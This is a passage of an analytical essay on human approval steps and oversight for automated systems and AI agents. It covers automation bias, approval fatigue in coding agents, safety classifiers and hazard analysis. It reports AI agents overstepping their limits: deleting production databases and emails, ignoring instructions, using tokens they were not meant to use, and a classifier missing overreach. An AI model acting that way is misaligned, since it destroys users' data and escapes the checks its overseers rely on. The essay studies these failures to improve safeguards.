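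Several labels are judgment calls. Replit's planning mode is only loosely a confirmation step, and xAI's approval rule applies to its employees rather than to Grok. Without those two, four of eight confirmation steps came after the failure. The evidence for both of xAI's measures is the company's own promise to introduce them. Uber's second operator counts as an attention check here, although that person's main job was recording data. The aviation reporting system followed a crash caused by a misunderstanding between people, not by a machine's mistake.

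A few systems also strongly affect the totals. Patriot accounts for half of the late confirmation steps, and Operator for four of the five checks that were present from the start. Of the 15 systems, 11 got at least one check late. Three others, Cruise, Facebook Trending and YouTube, are included only because they dropped a check. Operator is the only system whose listed checks were all there at launch.

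The count also depends on the evidence each label requires. It leaves out the default approval prompts in Amazon's Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code for lack of launch documents, although both may have been there from the first day. Companies also have little reason to announce that a competitor's accident exposed a weakness in their own product, so the count of zero for checks added after someone else's failure is probably due as much to companies not reporting such changes as to their not learning from others' failures.

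Other failures have no row because nobody has documented a later check. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, along with its automated snapshots. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally, but doesn't mention any new human check. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. The director thought the agent had lost an instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its conversation history. Like Replit's customer, the director had relied on an instruction rather than a confirmation step. If failures like these never led to a check, leaving them out makes companies look more responsive than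 they are.

### Why failed systems give the wrong share

Fourteen of the 15 systems are in the table because something went wrong with them. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 200 systems, and 150 of them start with a human check:

| | Start with a check | Start without one |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 150 | 50 |
| Systems that fail | 3 | 20 |
| Failed systems that then add a check | – | 15 |

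Of the 18 failed systems that ended up with a check, 3 had one from the start and 15, or 83 percent, added one after the failure. Those 15 make up only 9 percent of the 165 systems that have a check. The 83 percent is correct for failed systems, which are the ones that make the news, but it overstates how often checks come late across the industry.

A third measure is the share of failures that led to a new check, which was 15 of 23, or 65 percent. Counting what follows incidents, as Xiao and colleagues did, is a way to estimate this kind of share. Converting it into either of the other two measures requires knowing how many systems never failed.

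The 83 percent is also high because systems that start with a check rarely fail in this example. If checks made no difference and a tenth of each group failed, there would be 15 failures among the systems that started with a check and 5 among those that didn't. If four of those five then added a check, only 4 of the 19 failed systems with a check would have added it after failing, or 21 percent. A high share of late checks among famous failures could therefore mean that early checks prevent failures well, so the systems that have them rarely make the news.

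Public databases probably miss many problems that were caught early. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that a failure is much less likely to reach a public database if a company catches it and fixes it quietly. Internal monitoring revealed only 24 of the 480 incidents they examined. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 95 percent.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures, attacks and security weaknesses involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, somebody suffered actual harm in 8 percent of those where the agent needed approval and 54 percent of those where it was fully autonomous. These figures are easy to misread as showing that approval prevents harm.

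But the registry mixes real events with weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, few of which had hurt anyone. The approval group includes two records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, while the fully autonomous group includes 33. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show an effect of autonomy, and that nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry without knowing how many agents are in use. They also left the performance of safeguards out of their statistics because the sources covered it too poorly.

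A better estimate would start from a list of systems chosen without regard to whether they had failed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides one for AI agents, covering 30 widely used products selected for their capabilities and for the prominence of the product or its developer. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four run autonomously with no documented way to do so. Five offer a watch mode. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask before high-risk steps such as payments.

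The index shows which controls existed at the end of 2025, but it doesn't show which were added after a failure. Comparing it with the 2024 edition helps little, because Staufer and colleagues substantially changed both the selection criteria and the information they collected. Someone could still use the release notes of all 30 agents to date each control and compare it with the agent's first known failure. That would give the share of controls that came after a failure in this one field, though probably with many gaps, since 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact have no public information.

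## Whether the added check works, and why it weakens

A check added after a failure can prevent the next one, but only if the person doing it can notice a problem and act in time. Often they can't. For example, crashes continued after Tesla tightened its attention check. Researchers have known many of the reasons for decades, and most also apply to AI agents.

### What automation leaves for people to do

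Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of these reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poor at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

Monitoring gets worse as attention fades. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A classic way to keep operators alert was to make them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

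Taking over is hard because skills decline with disuse. An experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may have lost much of the skill needed to run it, and takeovers happen when something is wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The same could happen in programming, where many people who now approve an agent's commands learned to write such commands themselves, but their successors may not.

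Operators also often have too little time. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who has to step in within seconds, as the Patriot operators did, can use only the little information at hand. Bainbridge thought that failures that fast required a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

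The last problem is that the operator has to judge whether the computer is working properly, even though the computer is there because it makes some decisions better or faster than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." That seems too strong for today's AI agents, because a competent engineer would recognize many of their worst mistakes, such as deleting a live database, if the approval prompt clearly described the action.

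### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. It can make people follow bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several experiments in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for patients described on paper were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, even though explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias.

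The doctors in these experiments did worse when the AI was wrong, and those are the cases a human check is meant to catch. The experiments don't show that doctors do worse with AI overall, because good advice may help more often than bad advice hurts.

Practice with an algorithm doesn't necessarily teach people to disregard its poor recommendations. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after using the algorithm for several rounds and receiving an explanation of how it worked.

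An attentive reviewer can also fail to provide the intended protection. In field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Deference is harder to measure outside the laboratory. Spanish police agreed with VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases, which could mean that officers defer to it or that it is usually right. Comparing people's answers with the truth is more informative. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

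### Green's case against oversight laws

The London result is among the evidence that Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses to argue that many oversight rules ask for something people can't do. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
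|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human is enough to comply |
| Emphasize human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Automation bias persists after training, and explanations can increase misplaced trust |

The middle objection is that people who do disagree with the machine can add errors of their own, as American judges have. They have often overridden an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

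Green's other main argument is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences needs to be trustworthy in its own right. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that people can really oversee it, and then to get public approval.

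Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody knows the right answer when the judge decides, so mistakes are hard to recognize. A programmer who sees a command to delete a live database can more easily tell whether it is a mistake. The argument about legitimacy applies to AI agents more directly, because a company can point to its approval prompts to justify giving an agent broad access, even if users approve almost everything.

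### Checks that do catch errors

Green acknowledges some evidence that human checks can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children. YouTube's reviewers cleared many videos that its software had flagged. In both cases, people could use evidence beyond the machine's score.

Some designs make this kind of independent judgment more likely. People can record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in experiments that Green cites. Two people can also assess a case separately, because a second person who sees the first one's decision may go along with it.

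To counter fading attention, airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners something to find and shows the employer how often real threats might get through. EDPS recommends the idea but gives no figure for how much it improves detection. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting threats in the images avoids this problem because the machine doesn't appear to malfunction.

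To keep operators' skills from declining, Bainbridge suggested having them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Training that exposes people to the system's failures can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Even a capable reviewer needs permission to disagree with an automated system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

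Human checks can work, but the conditions they need take time and money, which automation was usually meant to save. An organization that adds a reviewer without providing those conditions may gain very little.

### Who takes the blame

A weak check can still help the company that installed it by giving it someone to blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whom Green cites on this point, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

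In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief both blamed the officers for how they had used it. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation" and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The officers should have investigated further, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96 percent of the time.

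After an accident, investigators can nearly always find an operator who broke a rule. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explains why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). People almost never follow written instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them couldn't foresee every situation. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. The violation that investigators point to may therefore have been normal practice before the accident.

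This makes assigning blame a poor way to learn how to prevent failures. EDPS suggests that if a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. The answer could lead to a better check, while a reprimand would leave the next controller with just as many alerts.

### Approval fatigue in AI agents

Too many alerts are also a problem for people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

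A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent. But many users had also stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

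Anthropic also had an outside company test 1,053 paid professional testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic then ran the same commands past its auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply this breakdown:

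| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of them even when fresh. They may have cared less because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that these problems probably don't reverse it.

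People did much better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set a rule in advance ("allow," "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action.

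People who set rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. Yan's comparisons imply that people who had to approve each action blocked about 60 percent, and automated review blocked 54 percent. Those who set rules mostly chose "ask," and then said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in that group.

The group with rules blocked less even though it saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, which is evidence against the theory that too many prompts are the whole problem. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected already, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether that was the cause. The 60 percent also isn't directly comparable with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test. Yan's prompts described everyday actions, while a programmer has to work out what a command will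 do.

That can be difficult even for an expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. (Some reports involve both.) For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so a clearer description of a single step won't always help.

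Anthropic's remedy was to ask people less often. It offers a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to set up, and auto mode, which became generally available in July 2026. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In those it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, and arguably a step backward for anyone who was reading each prompt carefully, which its later experiment suggests few people do.

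Software that learns from users' approvals could keep approving actions that users approved only because they were tired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time they had and the consequences of a mistake. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since someone who approves the same command ten times before a deadline may not want it approved automatically from then on.

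### Drift and sensible pruning

Organizations loosen checks in much the same way. According to Rasmussen, managers push to cut costs and workers try to save effort. Both make small changes that gradually move the work toward the limit of what is safe, although nobody has decided to take more risk.

Backup safeguards can hide this movement. If several protect against the same accident, dropping one has no visible effect, and each person's safety margin depends on what others have already dropped. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Staff in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, schedules and docking, and none could easily see how those decisions combined. Rasmussen thought preventing the final mistake would only have delayed such an accident, because something else would have set it off.

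People are especially likely to weaken or remove a human check after a quiet period, because they notice its burden every day but don't see the accidents it prevents. The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode after a war that seemed to go well, which fits this explanation. But not every check removed before a failure had eroded gradually. YouTube, for example, sent its reviewers home because of a pandemic.

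The theory has been easier to illustrate than to test. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns it into a computer simulation, in which pressure for performance produces the drift Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that most organizations behave this way. Rasmussen worked largely from accident investigations, which leave out companies that dropped a check and had no accident.

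Some of those companies were probably right to remove the check, since a useless check wastes time and can create false confidence. But a year without a serious failure afterwards is poor evidence of whether the check was needed. If such a failure would happen on average once every five years without the check, the company would still have about an 82 percent chance of no failure in the first year and a 67 percent chance of none in the first two.

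Better evidence comes from what the check catches. A company can record what its reviewers stop and plant test cases to see what they miss. If reviewers miss nearly all the planted cases, removing them loses little protection, although the danger remains and needs another safeguard. If they catch many and the company removes them because nothing has gone wrong lately, the removal looks like drift. It also matters whether the company first tested the replacement on the same cases and decided in advance what result would bring the old check back. With drift, there may be no such decision, only a growing number of exceptions.

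The rules that Claude Code users write for themselves look like drift by this standard. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and it seems unlikely that their work was becoming safer at that pace. The effect of experience is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users may have learned when to trust the agent, or they may not have had an accident yet. Comparing how often the two groups suffer damage on similar tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

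Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practice working near them. Auto mode makes the limits a little more visible by ignoring users' broadest rules, so the commands those rules cover still go to the classifier. Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default looks more like pruning than drift, because the company compared it with human approval beforehand and published the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But users who leave everything else to the classifier will get little practice at reviewing, so they may review those changes badly.

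## Deciding before release where a person must confirm

If people can review only a few of a system's actions well, someone has to choose which ones. A company can choose before release by working out what might go wrong, or it can wait and add review where failures occur. Some scholars of risk have argued that waiting is often safer.

### The case for learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to recover from them afterwards. Prevention takes money and attention, and it can block a technology that would have made people safer. Reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) explained that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could both predict a danger and know what to do about it.

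Wildavsky made the core of this argument in a letter written days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) pointed out that the first models of a technology are rarely reliable and improve because people find and fix their faults. With fewer trials, more faults stay uncorrected. He still favored guarding against the most likely and dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came.

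Trial and error works only if people can survive the errors, learn from them and recover from them. Some failures of AI agents meet these conditions fairly well. Railway's customers lost data, but nobody was physically hurt, and Railway added an undo within days. But the first crash caused by MCAS killed 189 people. An email that sends private data to the wrong person may do less harm, but nobody can take it back, and the sender may never notice the mistake.

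Wildavsky accepted part of this objection. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Short's objection about fairness is harder to answer. Wildavsky mostly added up benefits and harms across society, but a trial often benefits some people and harms others. For example, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who had no part in the test.

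The argument also assumes that a society runs many separate trials and can contain each failure, an assumption that is weaker for frontier AI. Short points out that backups spread risk only if they fail independently. Many companies build on the same few models, so one flaw can appear in all their products at once. Wildavsky might well have worried about this, since in the 1979 letter he recommended using a variety of energy sources and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the industry.

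### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was still easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause. The usual reason, given in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build other things around it.

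The second half of the dilemma applies to software too, even though a company can update a service in days, because customers build around the software. Railway couldn't easily add an approval step because of its customers' existing scripts, which they would have written differently if Railway had required approval from the beginning. A developer also can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them.

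The first half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks, at least for AI agents. Nobody could have predicted which customer would lose a database, but Railway had documented that deletions through its API were permanent. That was enough to show that these deletions might need an undo or a person's approval.

Policymakers face a similar problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive data.

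The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Wildavsky. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic AI risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but ask for a stronger justification when a restriction rests on harms nobody has yet seen. This is a good argument against banning a product on speculation, but it has much less force against asking a person to approve a few permanent deletions a day, which takes little effort and is easy to drop if it proves useless.

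Resilience seems to get too little attention. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), work on governing frontier AI focuses on prevention, such as testing and limits on use, and offers few proposals for coordinating responses to a crisis.

The two arguments lead to much the same advice for a company about to release an AI agent. The company should make as many actions as possible easy to undo, so that mistakes do little harm, and decide before release who must approve the others.

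### Finding the dangerous actions

Deciding where a person must confirm requires a list of what could go wrong. Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that might break, but software can cause an accident while working as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile if something was in the way. An antenna was blocking the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead.

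Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangers of this kind. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognize four ways:

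- The controller doesn't give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analysts have to state the circumstances in each entry, because few commands are always dangerous. Braking, for example, is essential after landing but can be fatal during takeoff. Finally, they work out what could lead to each unsafe command, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstanding.

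Leveson and Thomas insist on assuming the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if a backup or an alert operator would normally prevent the accident. Boeing instead gave the MCAS hazard a milder rating because it expected pilots to react quickly.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the problems the older methods found and many more, while taking less time and money. They teach and promote the method, so there is reason for some caution about their results. Google's engineers provide separate evidence in USENIX's *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. They say analyzing some of the company's most complex systems took weeks of engineers' time per analysis and uncovered hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. They don't say how many of those scenarios would have happened.

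In one of Google's examples, a program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. In 2021 it received wrong data about a critical service and scheduled a large cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had concentrated on whether the program calculated its cuts correctly and had paid less attention to its inputs and outputs, whereas STPA makes analysts examine all of these.

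### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer database and its email. One of the things the agent can do is delete records permanently. STPA's questions turn up several different dangers, and a confirmation step helps with only some of them:

| How deletion could be unsafe | Example | Would a confirmation step help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't delete when it should | A customer asks the company to erase their data, and the agent ignores the request | No, because the agent never proposes anything to approve |
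| The agent deletes when it shouldn't | It mistakes the live database for a test copy | Yes, if the prompt names the database |
| The timing is wrong | It deletes old records before the backup has finished | Yes, if the prompt shows the state of the backup |
| The deletion stops too soon | It removes customers but leaves their unpaid orders | No, because the person approved a complete deletion |

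For dangers that approval can't prevent, the company could keep a list of overdue requests and have the database cancel any deletion that doesn't finish. Language models can help with the tedious work of checking every command this way. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies a similar checklist to a system built on language models, reports that such models were effective at systematically exploring the possibilities. People still have to judge which possibilities matter.

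Because STPA assumes the worst case, the resulting list can be long, and the company needs a way to rank what is on it. Four ratings are useful: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how often the agent takes the action, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed. With invented numbers, a typical day might look like this:

| Action | Times a day | A serious mistake | Reversible? | Time to detection |
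|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer record | 1,500 | Staff get a wrong answer | Nothing to reverse | Days |
| Sort an incoming email | 300 | A complaint goes unread | Yes | Days |
| Edit a customer record | 180 | An order goes to the wrong address | Yes, from a saved copy | Weeks |
| Send an email | 18 | Private data reaches a stranger | No | Possibly never |
| Delete records permanently | 2 | The business can't operate | No | Hours |

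Confirming all 2,000 actions at 15 seconds each would take 8.3 hours, which is longer than most people's working day, and 15 seconds is rarely enough to notice anything subtle. Confirming only the 20 irreversible actions would take one hour, even at three minutes each. The company has to limit confirmation to those 20, though, because a three-minute check of each of the 180 edits would add nine hours.

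A rough calculation shows why the edits don't need approval. A confirmation step pays for itself if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss it would cause and *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose that reviewers cost $60 an hour and catch half of all mistakes. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong one costs $100,000, each confirmation saves $50 on average and costs $3. If one edit in 100 is wrong and costs $20 to correct, a confirmation saves 10 cents, while even a 15-second check costs 25.

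Before release, nobody knows how often the agent will make a disastrous mistake, which is Collingridge's problem again. But the company doesn't need an exact figure, because with these costs, confirming deletions is worthwhile as long as more than about one in 17,000 is wrong. The company can also tell from the database's design whether a deletion is permanent, so reversibility is a better starting point than probability for deciding what a person must confirm.

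The company can also change the ratings. Holding each outgoing email for ten minutes gives someone time to stop it, but only if they know it is waiting. Edits are reversible only if the saved copies last longer than it takes to notice a mistake. A 48-hour undo would be little use for a wrong address that nobody notices for three weeks. The company could keep copies for several months, or have someone check a sample of edits each day to find mistakes sooner.

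### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Rating actions one at a time misses the harm they can do in combination. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. It then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Changing the meeting and notifying people are both ordinary tasks. The user confirmed the new meeting time but wasn't asked about what the email would reveal.

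The same thing could happen in the company's database. A reviewer may approve an outgoing email without realizing that a detail in it came from a confidential record. The agent could also destroy data without the delete command, by blanking out customer records one edit at a time. Requiring approval for deletions would not catch this, but limiting how many records the agent can edit in an hour would.

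Nobody can rate every combination of actions by hand. Five kinds of action make 25 possible two-step sequences and 125 three-step sequences. An agent with 30 tools has 27,000 possible three-step sequences.

Doshi and colleagues avoid listing them by starting from the losses, as STPA does. They ask who could be affected, what those people value and which movements of data could harm them. They then write rules that fall into four groups:

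| Rule | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private data must not go into an email |
| Require | After changing an event, the agent must notify everyone attending |
| Allow | The first notice to each person needs no approval |
| Confirm | The user decides whether to include private information that the email may need |

Software outside the agent enforces the rules, so the agent can't ignore them the way Replit's agent ignored its instructions. The user gets a prompt only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

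Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of such a system, using a program that checks every possible sequence up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is promising, but the test used a model, not a working agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels. If nothing marks the medical appointment as private, the rule won't stop the agent from sharing it. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, which excludes many of the agents people use, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

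A list of actions can also be incomplete. The agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody had meant it to use. A company should list everything the agent's credentials permit, including what it could do with any passwords or tokens within its reach, and redo the list whenever the company adds a tool. The list will still miss something, so the company also needs backups and a way for staff to report near misses.

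### Laws that required a person early

Some legislatures required human involvement decades before automated decisions became common. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behavior on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision that involved judging someone's behavior.

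Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A human must therefore take part in such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision.

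The lawmakers chose which decisions to cover by how severely each could affect someone, so they didn't have to predict how the software would go wrong. This partly answers Collingridge, because people could see that losing a job or a loan was serious long before they knew how an algorithm might misjudge an applicant. But acting early didn't ensure that the human check would be a good one. As Green objects, an organization can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by giving a person a token role.

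Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. These requirements mostly concern overrides, but Article 14 also requires confirmation for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate.

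The EU postponed Article 14, along with other rules for high-risk AI, in July 2026, so it won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards.

That is a reasonable motive, since companies that have to guess what effective oversight means may build checks that don't work. But employers and banks will meanwhile get used to systems that mostly stay exempt until somebody redesigns them, and adding a check later could be expensive even if it would have been cheap to include in the original design.

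## What pre-deployment evaluations catch and what they miss

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behavior or safeguards before its release. It can lead to a new safeguard before the first failure only if someone imagines the failure, the test reveals it, and the people in charge of the release believe the result and act in time. Boeing anticipated that MCAS could fail, but its simulator test didn't reveal the problem because it left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

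Hazard analysis helps people imagine failures, but it will always miss some. Sidhu and colleagues expect surprises after release from deliberate attacks, unforeseen uses, and behavior that emerges only in use.

### Confirmations before Operator's launch

OpenAI completed all four steps with Operator, its browser agent. Before the launch in January 2025, its staff assumed that the agent would sometimes misunderstand a user or click on the wrong thing. To find out how often, they gave a version without safeguards 100 tasks like those they expected from users, such as shopping and managing email.

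The agent made 13 mistakes that caused at least some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as somewhat irreversible or possibly severe. In those cases, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong food.

Five in 100 is a rough estimate. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. Even 2 percent would be too high for an agent that sends emails and spends money, so OpenAI didn't need a precise figure to justify a safeguard.

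OpenAI sorted the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. It trained the model to ask for confirmation before the risky ones. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories, the model asked in an average of 92 percent of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. If that reduction applies equally to serious mistakes, about one serious mistake would remain in every 200 tasks.

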